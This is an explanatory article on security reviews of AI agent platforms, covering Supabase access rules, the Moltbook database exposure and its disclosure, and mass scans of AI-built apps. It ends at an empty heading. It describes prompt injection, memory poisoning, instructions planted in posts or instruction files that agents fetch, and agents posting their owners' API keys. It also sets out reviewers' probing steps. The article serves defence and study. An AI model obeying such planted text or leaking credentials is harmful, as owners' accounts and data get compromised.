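# Security Reviews of AI Agent Platforms and the Data They Expose

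## What an AI agent platform stores and what a security review checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other software, such as searching files, sending email or running a command. An AI agent platform is a service that hosts, connects or coordinates agents and stores the data they work with. That data includes conversations and settings, and usually the keys the agents use to access outside services. A security review of a platform tests who can read this data, who can change it and which keys a stranger could steal. Some of the faults reviewers find have long been found in web applications, such as a database table without access rules. Others arise only because a language model reads the stored text and acts on it.

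Research on the subject is new. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 papers published from 2023 to October 2025, including 51 on attack methods and 60 on defence methods. Its list of real incidents already includes servers that exposed users' chats and credentials.

### The parts of a platform and the path of one request

Kim and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment in which the tools operate. The model reads the task, plans the steps and decides on each action. Memory holds background knowledge and a history of earlier actions. Tools are functions the agent can call. Some only retrieve information, while others change something, for example by writing a file. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds parts that matter more to an operator, including the permissions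 and credentials behind each tool and the logs of what the agent did.

A platform ties these parts together with a gateway, the program that links an agent to its model, message channels and tools. A database and a credential store sit behind the gateway. The credential store may be a separate vault or a table in that database. Many tools reach the agent through an MCP server, which connects it to a tool or data source using a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

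Kim and colleagues illustrate the workflow with a request to update a file. On a platform, the same request leaves records. Suppose a shop owner messages her agent from a chat app and asks it to add two late deliveries to a shared list. The gateway picks up the message with a token that the chat service issued, and the database stores the text, the sender and the time. The gateway then loads the agent's settings (its standing instructions, its model and the tools it may use) and any relevant memory, and sends everything to the model provider with a second credential, the model key. The model returns a request to read the file, so the gateway takes a third credential, the token for the file service, from the credential store. The file's contents go into the conversation history. The model produces the new text, a second tool call writes it to the file, and the reply goes out through the chat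 app. The platform may also save a memory ("deliveries are in this file") and a log of every step.

To handle one sentence from the shop owner, the platform has used three credentials and left a copy of her file in the conversation history, and perhaps another in the log. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting how long memory keeps sensitive data and who may read it, and stripping personal details from logs. A platform without such limits accumulates a fairly complete record of its users' affairs, mostly as a by-product of handling their requests.

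### Why a stored key differs from a stored password

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user signs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the hashes still has to guess passwords one by one, and a suitable hash function makes each guess slow.

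Most keys in a credential store are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use them immediately. The platform must send the original key to the file service on every call, so it cannot store only a hash. Encryption helps if the server encrypts each key before storing it and keeps the decryption key somewhere else, because a stranger who reads the table then gets only encrypted text. Full-disk encryption does not help here, because the database returns each row already decrypted.

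A hash is enough when a system only has to recognise a key or record which one a caller used. Supabase's developer guide *API keys* recommends logging a hash of the key or at most six characters of its random part. A log that keeps whole keys is a second credential store, usually with weaker protection.

An agent is useful roughly in proportion to the number of services it can act on, so one platform comes to hold keys to accounts at unrelated companies. The shop owner's agent already needs three keys. If she adds a calendar, a code repository and a payment service, a few rows in one database give access to her accounts at six companies. None of those companies can easily tell a thief's request from the agent's, because both carry the same credential. After a theft, the owner has to revoke and replace each key at the company that issued it, because changing her password on the platform doesn't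 disable the stolen keys. How much a thief gains depends on what each key permits, which might be reading one calendar or controlling an entire account. Issuers have begun to offer narrower keys. Supabase, for example, lets owners restrict access tokens to particular projects and permissions, including for its MCP server, a feature that became generally available in October 2026.

### How a hosted database answers a browser directly

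Supabase, a company that hosts databases running the open-source system Postgres, appears in several of the best-documented reviews, and its design explains much of what reviewers find. In a traditional web application, the browser sends requests to a server program, which the developer writes to check who is asking before it fetches anything from the database. Supabase lets developers skip writing that program. According to Supabase's *Data API*, a ready-made server stands between the application and the database and generates a web interface from the structure of the tables. A table named "posts", for example, gets its own web address, and a browser can request rows from it.

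Every request carries a key that identifies the application component that sent it. The publishable key ships inside the web page or mobile app, where anyone can extract it, so Supabase intends it to give only limited access. The service key, which Supabase now calls a secret key, belongs on servers. In older projects, the two keys are called "anon" and "service_role". Supabase plans to retire these older keys by the end of 2026, but creating new keys does not disable the old ones. They keep working until the project's owner disables them, so an old service key that a reviewer finds in a forgotten file may well still work.

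A user who signs in receives a token, which the browser sends along with the publishable key. Supabase uses the credentials in each request to assign it one of three database roles: one for signed-out visitors, one for signed-in users and one for servers that hold the service key. The server role has an attribute that makes Postgres skip the row-level rules. Supabase rejects service keys sent from a browser, which catches a common mistake, but an attacker can still use a leaked key with other tools. An agent that holds a service key can also reach every row in the project, including rows its user should not see.

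### How row level security decides a request

Postgres makes two checks before it returns or changes any data. It first checks whether the role has a grant, which is permission to perform an operation on a table. The operations that matter here are reading, inserting, updating and deleting. Without the grant, Postgres returns an error. If the grant exists, Postgres applies row level security (RLS), a set of rules that determine which rows each user may read or change.

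Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes each rule, or policy, as a condition that Postgres adds to every query on the table. A typical policy on a table of messages requires that the row's owner identifier match the identifier of the signed-in user. When a user requests all messages, Postgres returns only hers. A signed-out visitor has no identifier, so the comparison fails on every row and the result is empty. Two conditions apply to changes. The first selects the existing rows that a user may alter, and the second limits what the altered row may contain, which prevents a user from reassigning her own row to somebody else.

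If RLS is on and no policies exist, the publishable key gives no access to the table's rows. If RLS is off, any role with a grant can read or change every row that the grant covers. On older Supabase projects, all three roles automatically received grants for all four operations on each new table in the database's standard public area, so if a developer forgot to turn on RLS for a table there, anyone with the publishable key could read and change its data.

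For example, a small agent platform might have three tables. "Agents" holds each agent's settings, "messages" holds private conversations and "posts" holds a public feed. An owner may read and change her own agents and messages. Everyone may read posts, but only the owner of a post may change it. The developer has turned on row-level security (RLS), written these rules as policies and kept the old default grants.

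| Table | Anonymous visitor | Signed-in owner | Server with service key |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents | reads nothing, writes nothing | reads own rows, writes own rows | reads all, writes all |
| messages | reads nothing, writes nothing | reads own rows, writes own rows | reads all, writes all |
| posts | reads all, writes nothing | reads all, writes own rows | reads all, writes all |

If the developer turns RLS off and leaves the grants alone, the policies remain in the database but Postgres no longer applies them.

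| Table | Anonymous visitor | Signed-in owner | Server with service key |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents | reads all, writes all | reads all, writes all | reads all, writes all |
| messages | reads all, writes all | reads all, writes all | reads all, writes all |
| posts | reads all, writes all | reads all, writes all | reads all, writes all |

The visitor can now do anything the server can. The application would look the same, because its own pages might still request only the current user's rows. This is partly why such faults survive for months. Moltbook, an agent social network, had this kind of gap, and anyone could read and change its database.

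Supabase (2026) announced in April that new tables would need an explicit grant before the Data API could reach them. This became the default for new projects on May 30, and the company set October 30 as the date for existing ones. Supabase explained that a human used to review each database change and turn on RLS along the way, whereas agents and AI coding tools now create tables that nobody inspects. On a new project, forgetting to turn on RLS therefore produces an error instead of an open table. However, existing tables keep their old grants, and a developer who responds to the error by granting everything to every role, without RLS, recreates the situation shown in the second grid.

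RLS can also fail to protect data even when it is on. A policy may let everyone read a table that should be private. Views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, bypass RLS by default, so a view over "messages" may return every conversation. RLS policies also control access to rows, but secrets often sit in a column. For example, a developer may let everyone read "agents" so that visitors can see the name of the agent that wrote each post. If that table also has a column for the agent's model key, every visitor can read the key too. It is safer to put credentials in a separate table that no browser role can access.

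### Read exposure, write exposure and prompt injection

Read exposure means an unauthorised party can see stored data, and write exposure means they can change it. The two need separate tests because they have separate controls, so a visitor may have permission to read data but not to insert, update or delete it. On an agent platform, write exposure can be more serious than read exposure, which gets the attention in most databases because it leaks personal information. Someone who can change a row in "agents" can rewrite the standing instructions of another person's agent, which will then act on them with its owner's credentials. Someone who can insert a row in "messages" can forge a request from the owner. Kim and colleagues describe a related attack, memory poisoning, in which an attacker alters what an agent has stored so that it later relies on false knowledge or follows planted instructions.

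Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a soup recipe on a web page, and the page's author has added a line asking any AI system that reads it to finish with a rhyme about turnips. The injection works if the model, which receives the request and the recipe as one stream of text, treats the added line as part of the request. Kim and colleagues call this form indirect because the attacker plants the text somewhere the agent will look. In the direct form, the attacker can add text to the user's own input. The same mechanism does harm when the agent can read private data and send it out. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched, in which a specially written e-mail could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without a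 click from the user.

Row-level security (RLS) does not stop prompt injection. A compromised agent reads rows that its role permits it to read, and the database cannot detect whether a query serves the user or an attacker. Exposed write access makes injection easier, because an attacker who can insert rows does not have to rely on the agent visiting a malicious web page.

### The steps of a review

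Most reviews, formal or informal, follow the same steps. The reviewer first decides which systems, accounts and kinds of request to cover, and whether to attempt any changes. Under a contract, the client agrees to these limits. A researcher without a contract has to set them alone, and usually sends only requests that an ordinary visitor could send and changes nothing that belongs to anyone else.

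The reviewer next maps everything that a caller can reach. Supabase's *Aikido*, a listing for a partner company's scanner, describes a procedure for Supabase applications. The scanner collects a website's JavaScript files, extracts the publishable key, identifies the database project it belongs to, confirms that the key is valid and lists the tables. Listing the tables has become harder. Until spring 2026, callers could use the publishable key to retrieve a complete description of the exposed tables and their columns. According to Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), the company removed this access from new projects starting on March 11 and from existing ones on April 8, after finding that less than 0.1% of projects had made such a request in the previous day. A reviewer without inside access now has to collect table names from the application's code and traffic, or guess them, and can miss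 some. Anyone who knows the name of an unprotected table can still access its data.

The reviewer tests access by trying each operation on each table in each role. On a platform with many customers, this requires two test accounts, so that one can try to reach the other's rows. This checks tenant isolation, the separation between customers. When a policy hides a row from a user who tries to update it, Postgres reports that zero rows matched but raises no error, which a careless tester might mistake for a successful write. A tester might also take an empty result as proof of safety, when the target row may have changed anyway. Supabase advises developers to read the target row again afterwards, using an account that can see it.

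Proof of impact gets the recipient of a technical finding to act on it. Khaled Hassan (2025), writing for the testing company DeepStrike, gives an example in *How misconfigured Supabase APIs exposed sensitive data across thousands of organizations*. During a test for a client, Hassan recognised a Supabase application from a label in its web traffic and requested its table of users. That request failed, but one for a smaller batch returned the private records of 100 users. Another returned every active project on the platform, including any that its owner meant to keep private. A count of the rows and a single record from a test account would arguably have established the same fault while exposing fewer people.

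The report then lists the affected tables, the missing control and the steps that reproduce the fault, and goes to whoever can fix it. After the repair, a retest repeats the original requests. It should also check related tables, such as teams or projects, which Hassan notes developers sometimes leave open when they protect the user table. If the exposed rows contained credentials, the retest should also confirm that the old keys no longer work, because closing the table doesn't stop someone from using keys they have already copied.

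### Kinds of review

In an outside review, researchers test a live service without special access or a contract. The problems they find are hard to dispute because any stranger could do the same things. If they find no problem, that is weak evidence that none exists, because they may have missed a table or lacked the right type of account, and they generally cannot test writes beyond their own records.

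A mass scan applies one narrow test to a very large number of sites. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the German security firm Crissy Field scanned 159,041 projects made with Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. The researchers sent read-only requests with the key that each page gives its visitors. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* reports that the security company UpGuard tried to read a table named "users" on each of about 300,000 domains. Such scans are good at showing how common a fault is, but they miss some cases. For example, a database that keeps its customers in a table with another name passes UpGuard's test even if it is open. Counting readable tables can also overstate the number of leaks, since some tables, like the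 posts in the example above, are public on purpose.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope. Without source code, the testers work roughly as an outside attacker would, except that they are allowed to attempt writes and can ask for test accounts. With source code, they can also read the server programs that hold the service key. RLS does not apply to these programs, so one that fails to check who is calling will return any row to anyone, and that mistake can be very hard to find from the outside. After his client's test, Hassan obtained a list of companies that use Supabase and found "hundreds, possibly thousands" that appeared to be open to the same problem. He reported it privately, and many of them fixed it. The estimate comes from a company that sells such tests, and the article does not explain how he counted.

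A configuration audit examines the settings with an administrator's access. The auditor lists the exposed tables, grants, policies, views and database functions. Supabase's *Securing your API* singles out functions because RLS does not cover them and Postgres lets every role call a new one by default. An audit finds tables that an outsider could not have named, and parts of it run automatically. Supabase's Security Advisor flags common problems, and its RLS Tester, added as a preview in April 2026, shows which policies apply when a given role reads a table. The tester runs only read queries, so checking write exposure needs another method. Automatic checks also cannot determine what the developer intended, and a rule that lets everyone read is correct on "posts" but a serious fault on "messages". Supabase therefore tells developers to record their intentions as tests that cover allowed and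 refused requests for all four operations, for both visitors and signed-in users.

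## Moltbook, an agent social network whose database anyone could read and change

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents can post, comment and vote, while people may only watch. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, launched it in late January 2026 and said that AI had written all of its code. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. The site kept its data in Supabase, but nobody had set up row-level rules, which limit the rows each user can read or change. A security company and an independent researcher each noticed this within the first four days.

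Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and can give an agent access to the owner's files, passwords and online accounts. To use Moltbook, an agent installs a "skill", a text file of instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then joins and uses the site. The agent registers with a single request, which needs no credentials, and a person then confirms ownership by posting on X. The agent also adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a schedule of recurring tasks. After that, it regularly fetches a second instruction file from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting. *Form Without Function* gives the interval as 30 minutes, whereas Li gives at least four hours. Moltbook changed its instruction files several times in the first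 weeks, which may account for the difference.

### From the page's code to the private messages

The fullest account of the fault is *Hacking Moltbook*, which the cloud security company Wiz published on February 2. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, wrote it. The reviewers started as ordinary visitors and found the address of a Supabase project and its publishable key in the JavaScript files that every browser downloads from the site.

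Finding the key showed only that Moltbook used Supabase and that a browser could address the database directly. Wiz notes that such a key is not by itself a sign of a security failure, but some later accounts treat its exposure as the fault. Okta's *Agents run amok* says Moltbook included the key in the page by mistake, and Fortune (2026) reports keys in the page's source as the main finding. Removing the key from the page would not have fixed the problem, because the tables would have stayed open to anyone who had already copied it.

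The reviewers next tested whether they could read the database without an account. They requested the names and keys of a few agents, and the database returned the keys of some of the site's most popular ones. With RLS on and no policy allowing the request, they would have received an empty list or an error. Each agent's record also held a verification code and a claim token, which a person uses to take ownership of the agent. The test showed that a stranger could collect the credentials needed to post as somebody else's agent.

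Even with the table open, Moltbook could have limited the damage by storing hashes of the agents' keys instead of the keys themselves. It issued the keys and only had to check them when an agent made a request, so hashes would have been enough, and a stranger who read the table would not have found a working key.

In the third step, the reviewers mapped the rest of the database. They requested tables under guessed names, and when a guess was wrong, the error message included the name of a similar table that did exist. They also queried a second interface, which uses the query language GraphQL and can return a description of the data behind it. With these two methods, Wiz found the database's full layout and counted about 4.75 million exposed records across multiple tables.

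The reviewers then found a table of 4,060 private conversations between agents, with no encryption and no access rule. Some conversations contained credentials for other companies' services, including plain-text OpenAI keys that one agent had passed to another. The database's layout could not have revealed these credentials, so somebody had to open or search the messages. The exposure extended beyond Moltbook, since a thief could use the keys at OpenAI without accessing Moltbook again.

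### What the large numbers count

The 1.5 million tokens in Wiz's headline match the number of agents that Moltbook claimed to have registered. Far fewer were active. Li found 55,932 different authors in public posts and a portion of the comments up to February 10. That count excludes agents that only read, but most of the 1.5 million tokens probably belonged to accounts that had never done anything.

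The database listed about 17,000 human owners. Wiz divided the number of agents by the number of owners, got 88 agents each and concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. This assumes that the agents had owners. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, Jameson O'Reilly, the independent researcher who found the same fault, said that people had verified only a little over 16,000 accounts, roughly one per owner. If so, nearly all of the other 1.47 million had no confirmed owner, and the ratio cannot be used to tell whether a few scripts or many people created them. Wiz's stronger evidence is that registration had no rate limit, so one person could create any number of agents with a simple loop, and that a person could publish an "agent" post with an ordinary web request.

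Wiz's headline gives a total of 35,000 email addresses, but the tables it describes add up to more than 46,000. One held the details of more than 17,000 owners, and another held 29,631 further addresses from people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. Wiz does not explain the difference. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, and VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* both repeat the total of 35,000 without a breakdown.

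One possible explanation is that many owners had left no address. The reviewers' request for owners' details skipped rows without one, which suggests that such rows existed, and the verification process that Gizmodo describes required only a post on X. In that case, about 5,400 owners would have given an address, though this is a guess from the published figures. OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives another total, more than 25,000 accounts. The 29,631 sign-up addresses are the best-supported number, because Wiz ties them to a particular table.

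### Four rounds of fixes

Nagli first wrote to Moltbook's maintainer through a direct message on X. Wiz's timeline, in UTC, shows how the repair went from there.

| Time | Event | Still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 31, 21:48 | First contact | Everything |
| 22:06 | Report of the open agents table | Everything |
| 23:29 | First fix closes agents, owners and site administrators | Private messages, notifications, votes, follows, changes to posts, three tables not yet found |
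| Feb 1, 00:13 | Second fix closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows | Changes to posts, three tables not yet found |
| 00:31 | Reviewers find that they can change posts | Same as above |
| 00:44 | Third fix blocks the changes | Three tables not yet found |
| 00:50 | Reviewers find open tables of sign-ups, identity checks and developer apps | The same three tables |
| 01:00 | Fourth fix closes the remaining tables | Nothing that the reviewers knew of |

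The repair took just under three hours from the report. The first two rounds dealt with data that strangers should not see, and left out the table of posts because everyone may read posts. Someone who secures a database by looking for private tables will skip the public ones, and visitors to Moltbook could still edit those after the first two rounds.

Without signing in, the reviewers replaced the title and text of a live post with Nagli's handle and the words "responsible disclosure test", which showed that the database accepted strangers' changes to posts. Wiz concludes that the same request would have worked on any post, which follows if no rule distinguished one row from another.

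The report also claims write access to every table. That is likely, because older Supabase projects granted broad permissions by default. But this edit is the only write the report describes, and it came after the first two fixes had closed the most sensitive tables. It remains unproven that a stranger could have altered an agent's record earlier that evening, for example by replacing its key.

The sequence also shows a limit of outside review. RLS is set separately on each table, so each table stayed open until the reviewers found it, even though Wiz traces the whole incident to a single configuration setting and O'Reilly thought two database statements would have fixed it. An administrator could have listed all the tables without RLS at the start and closed them in one pass. Some pages might have stopped working until somebody wrote suitable policies, but that seems acceptable for a forum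 three days old.

### Why write access matters more when agents read the posts

A stranger who could edit Moltbook posts could do more than spread lies or deface the site, because its readers included programs that could act on what they read, using their owners' accounts. Roytburg warns that an attacker could insert instructions into a post and potentially millions of agents would pick them up automatically. That figure takes the registered total at face value. Wiz refers to thousands of agents, which fits the activity data better.

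Anyone could register an agent and publish a post, so an attacker did not need the open database to put text in front of agents. Attackers were already doing this. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) searched nine days of public posts and comments for attack patterns and found 15,915 matches, 3.7% of them prompt injection. Write access to the database was more useful to an attacker than an ordinary account, because a stranger could rewrite a post that already had a large audience and have it appear under the name of an agent that others had reason to trust.

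O'Reilly also told Gizmodo that an agent returning to Moltbook reads its own earlier posts, so someone who controls its account can plant instructions there that the agent may treat as its own past decisions. This is the memory poisoning that Kim and colleagues describe, carried out through a public website. Telling an agent to distrust strangers' posts might not prevent this, since the planted text would come from the agent's own account.

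It is unclear how often such an attack would succeed. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17% discussed the post as if it were philosophy. These shares are based on the wording of the replies, so they cannot show what any agent then did with its owner's files. They also give little idea of how agents respond to planted commands, because so few of the matches were prompt injection. No account of the incident documents an attack that used the open write access.

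Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents followed whatever was in the checklist they fetched at each heartbeat and mostly ignored softer advice elsewhere. For instance, Moltbook's encouragement to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step in that checklist. An attacker would therefore gain most by changing the instruction file. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to this risk, noting that every connected agent was fetching instructions from one website, where the owner or an intruder could change them at any time. The published evidence does not show that the database fault let anyone change that file. Wiz reports changing a post, and nothing in its account suggests that the instruction file was in an exposed table.

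### Whether the review was "non-intrusive"

Wiz calls its work a non-intrusive review, done by browsing like normal users, and Fortune repeats the label. The label fits the first step, since every visitor's browser downloads the same files. It fits the later steps much less well, because normal users do not request other agents' keys from the database or read other people's private messages. The reviewers appear to have kept some of these requests small, and Wiz says it has deleted all the data it accessed.

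The edit to the live post does not fit, because it changed what every reader saw, including any agent that fetched the post in the meantime. Nagli also could not undo the change, because the third fix blocked him along with everyone else. Moltbook's team deleted the content a few hours later. Wiz does not say whether the original text survived or who had written the post. The harm was trivial if the post was the reviewers' own.

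The write test can reasonably be defended because it exposed a hole that two rounds of fixes had missed and gave Moltbook conclusive proof of it. The replacement text was harmless and carried Nagli's handle. Without a successful write, the team might have stopped for the night believing the problem was fixed. The reviewers would also have learned less from a request that matched no rows.

But they could have registered an agent, published a post and tried to change it without signing in. If that had worked, it would have proved the same fault without touching anyone else's data. They had also been in contact with the maintainer for more than two and a half hours and could have asked first. 404 Media, the news site that published O'Reilly's finding, took more care over consent. It checked his claim by changing only his own Moltbook account, with his permission. "Low-volume" would describe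 Wiz's review better than "non-intrusive".

### O'Reilly's finding and the question of earlier access

O'Reilly's discovery became public on January 31, the day Nagli first wrote to Moltbook. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) summarises the 404 Media report. O'Reilly had found the Supabase address and publishable key in the website and used them to reach every agent's secret key, claim token and verification code, along with the records linking agents to owners. 404 Media confirmed that the keys were accessible and showed that an outsider could take control of O'Reilly's account. The two investigations support each other because they reached the same tables separately, and the journalists also tested an actual takeover, which Wiz does not report trying.

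O'Reilly told Gizmodo that an attacker could also have used the claim tokens and verification codes to take over any of the 1.47 million unverified accounts before their real owners finished setting them up. This would have been a more lasting theft than copying a posting key, because the attacker would have become the registered owner.

The three hours in Wiz's timeline run from Wiz's own report, and Moltbook had probably known of the problem for about a day by then. O'Reilly had already contacted Schlicht and offered to help, and Schlicht had replied that he would have AI try to fix the problem. O'Reilly sent instructions and heard nothing for a day, during which he discovered that the fault affected the whole system. Publicity may have helped Wiz's warning get a faster response.

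Neither investigation could show whether anyone else had used the fault first. Only Moltbook and its database host could have held access logs, and Wiz cites none. Two parties found the fault within days, using methods that any web developer could follow, so it is quite plausible that a third party found it and told nobody. The content itself offers little evidence, because a post published with a stolen key looks the same as one from the real agent, and an edit to a row replaces the old text unless the operator keeps a history.

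This uncertainty extends to research on the site. Li, for example, uses the timing of posts to separate agents that run on a schedule from those that people prompt by hand. A post made with a stolen key would break an agent's rhythm in the same way as one its owner prompted, so the method can't tell the two apart for the days when the keys were exposed.

### Credentials that agents published themselves

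Some keys leaked without any fault in the database, because agents wrote them into public posts. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues searched all of an archive of the site for eight kinds of sensitive text and found 25,376 matches. The archive contains 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments made by 27,269 agents from January 28 to February 5. Another research group had collected it by watching the site without interacting with it.

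The most serious category was API keys, with 572 matches across 101 agents, or about one agent in 270. At least one string had the format of a key for Anthropic's models. The search also found 5,818 matches for environment variables, the settings where programs often store secrets, and 6,128 references to system prompts, which hold an agent's standing instructions.

These are pattern matches, and the paper does not report any attempt to test whether the 572 keys worked. Not testing them was proper, since trying a stranger's key means using that person's account. However, the total includes an unknown share of invented examples, placeholders and cancelled keys, and it may count the same key several times. A match for a system prompt is even weaker evidence, because an agent could trigger it just by discussing the subject.

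The matches were very unevenly spread. A single agent produced 8,118 of them, all environment variables, network addresses and internal links. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some operators ran automated tools to collect credentials from other agents. That could explain the concentration, but so could one badly configured agent that kept posting its own logs.

Zerhoudi and colleagues later gathered a much larger collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, and again found leaked keys and login tokens. They report that these stayed up because the site's content filtering did not work. Only 1,084 of the comments received any downvotes. Anyone can download the collections both groups used, so a key in a public post may survive in copies after Moltbook deletes the original, unless the compilers removed it. The owner's only reliable remedy is to cancel the key.

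The posts were public by design, so RLS would not have prevented any of this. The missing control was a check for credentials in an agent's text before it leaves the owner's computer, or a setup in which the model never sees the key. The private messages needed both kinds of protection. An access rule would have kept strangers out, but it would not have stopped an agent from sending its owner's OpenAI key to another agent.

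### The reset of the keys and the platform since

O'Reilly doubted that Moltbook would replace the exposed keys. He told Gizmodo that a reset would lock out every agent, and that Moltbook could not send out new keys unless it had recorded a contact for each owner. He assumed that no reset had happened, but he seems to have said so before the site restarted on February 3. Li reports that Moltbook reset all agents' tokens before that restart and that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. VKTR also reports a forced reset of every key.

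Li gives two dates for the start of the shutdown, January 31 and February 1. Only February 1 fits his figure of about 44 hours offline, since the site came back at about 13:25 UTC on February 3. It also fits Wiz's timeline, in which the reviewers were still editing a post after midnight on February 1. If the site went down at about 17:35 UTC on February 1, as the time in Li's account implies, stolen keys could have worked for some 18 hours after the first fix closed the agents table.

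Li looks for signs of the reset in the agents' behaviour. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which suggests that people were reconnecting their agents by hand. But the paper also says that scheduled agents needed no reconnection and came back before the people did. These claims cannot both be right, so the evidence for the reset is mainly the direct reports of it.

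A reset at Moltbook also did not cancel the OpenAI keys in the private messages. Only the keys' owners could do that, through OpenAI, and Wiz does not say whether anyone warned them.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. In October, Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) found 2.92 million registered agents on the site's own counter, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified owner. Owners now have to confirm an email address as well as publish a code on X, which gives Moltbook the way to contact them that O'Reilly thought it lacked. The site may also make an agent solve a puzzle before accepting its post. Its instructions still tell agents to return every 30 minutes, so one altered text could still reach many programs. Exame collected posts through the public interface, and neither it nor the academic groups tested the database. Wiz's check on February 1 is therefore the latest outside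 test that these accounts describe.

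## Mass scans of Supabase databases behind AI-built apps

Wiz's review covered only Moltbook, so it could not show how many other sites had the same gap. Several security firms have tried to find out by sending the same kind of request to many sites. The two largest scans, by UpGuard and Crissy Field, each found thousands of databases that anyone could read without signing in, often containing personal data. The share of sites with exposed personal data ranges from 3% to 30%, depending on the test and the denominator. Both firms only tried to read data, so their counts provide little evidence of whether strangers could also change it, as they could at Moltbook.

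### How the two large scans worked

UpGuard published *Everything Everywhere* in late September 2026. Clubic reports that UpGuard's researchers looked for sites that use Supabase in BuiltWith, which records the technologies websites use, and in the JavaScript files of sites in Google's Chrome UX Report, a dataset on how websites perform for Chrome users. This gave them about 300,000 domains. They tried to read a table named "users" on each one, using the site's own publishable key, and could read tables in 16,326 databases. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page that advertises a competing scanner, 9,104 of these held personal data. A smaller number held passwords or login tokens.

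One of the worst cases, described in Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026), was a valet parking service in the north-eastern United States that exposed the licence plates and tipping history of more than 100,000 customers, with free-text notes about them. An African consulate in France exposed records on 25,000 people, including which emergency housing each one lived in. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that a Canadian immigration service had stored 884 passwords as plain text. Another database belonged to a "SIM farm" in the Philippines that intercepted verification codes for use in fraud. Its 100,000 text messages included ordinary messages between ride-hailing drivers and passengers who had nothing to do with the farm.

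Crissy Field started from the app builder Lovable instead of the database host. It took the addresses of 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and checked what each project's database would return to a visitor who had not signed in. It published the results in November 2026, alongside a report in the business newspaper Handelsblatt. Cybernews reports that 34,545 of the projects used Supabase, 24,664 of those returned records, and 7,403 sites had readable email addresses, spread over more than 10,500 tables. One service provider exposed over 1,000 passport records. A property management company exposed AI-generated summaries of its internal emails about tenants and owners, which a stranger could read much faster than the emails themselves.

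### What each percentage measures

The same counts produce very different percentages.

| Count | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16,326 readable databases (UpGuard) | about 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | 5.4% |
| 9,104 databases with personal data (UpGuard) | about 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | 3.0% |
| 24,664 projects that returned records (Crissy Field) | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | 71% |
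| 7,403 sites with readable email addresses (Crissy Field) | 24,664 projects that returned records | 30% |
| 7,403 sites with readable email addresses (Crissy Field) | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | 21% |
| 7,403 sites with readable email addresses (Crissy Field) | 159,041 Lovable projects | 4.7% |

UpGuard calculated its 5.4% by dividing the number of databases by the number of domains. One database can serve several domains, such as a live site and its test copy, and a domain may still show traces of Supabase after its owner has stopped using it. Correcting for either would raise the share.

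Asking only for "users" probably lowers the figure too, since it misses open tables with other names. Supabase keeps sign-in accounts in a separate area that the Data API does not expose by default, so developers often store user details in their own table, named something like "profiles". Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps*, a smaller scan by a company that sells security tools, lists the tables it most often found open, starting with "leads" on ten sites, "profiles" on eight, "contact_submissions" on seven and "admin_users" on five.

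Other errors push the count up. A readable "users" table may contain only display names that the site already shows publicly, or invented people in an abandoned demo. The 9,104 databases with personal data are therefore a better measure of the problem than the 16,326 readable ones, although a few of the 9,104 may also be demos.

Crissy Field's 71% is almost useless as a measure of leaks because it includes every site that shows database content to visitors on purpose, such as a restaurant site that displays its menu.

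The 30% isn't a leak rate either. It covers only projects that returned something, leaving out the 9,881 that returned nothing, including any that had locked their tables properly. It counts projects that returned email addresses, some of which may be business contacts that the owner wants people to see. It would miss a project that exposed medical notes or private messages without an email address. Dividing by all 34,545 Supabase projects gives 21%, but that figure still relies on email addresses to identify leaks.

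Crissy Field's 21% and UpGuard's 3% come from different tests. Crissy Field looked for email addresses wherever it could read them, whereas UpGuard asked for one table, so Crissy Field would have found more exposed data even on the same sites. The two figures are therefore not evidence that Lovable apps leak seven times as often as other Supabase sites.

These figures also can't be scaled up to all of Lovable. The 159,041 projects in the scan are about 0.3% of the more than 50 million the company reports, and they are not a random sample. An archive like Common Crawl mostly picks up pages that other pages link to, which favours finished public sites over private experiments. The public sites may hold more real data, but their owners may also have been more careful.

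### Whether AI wrote the exposed apps

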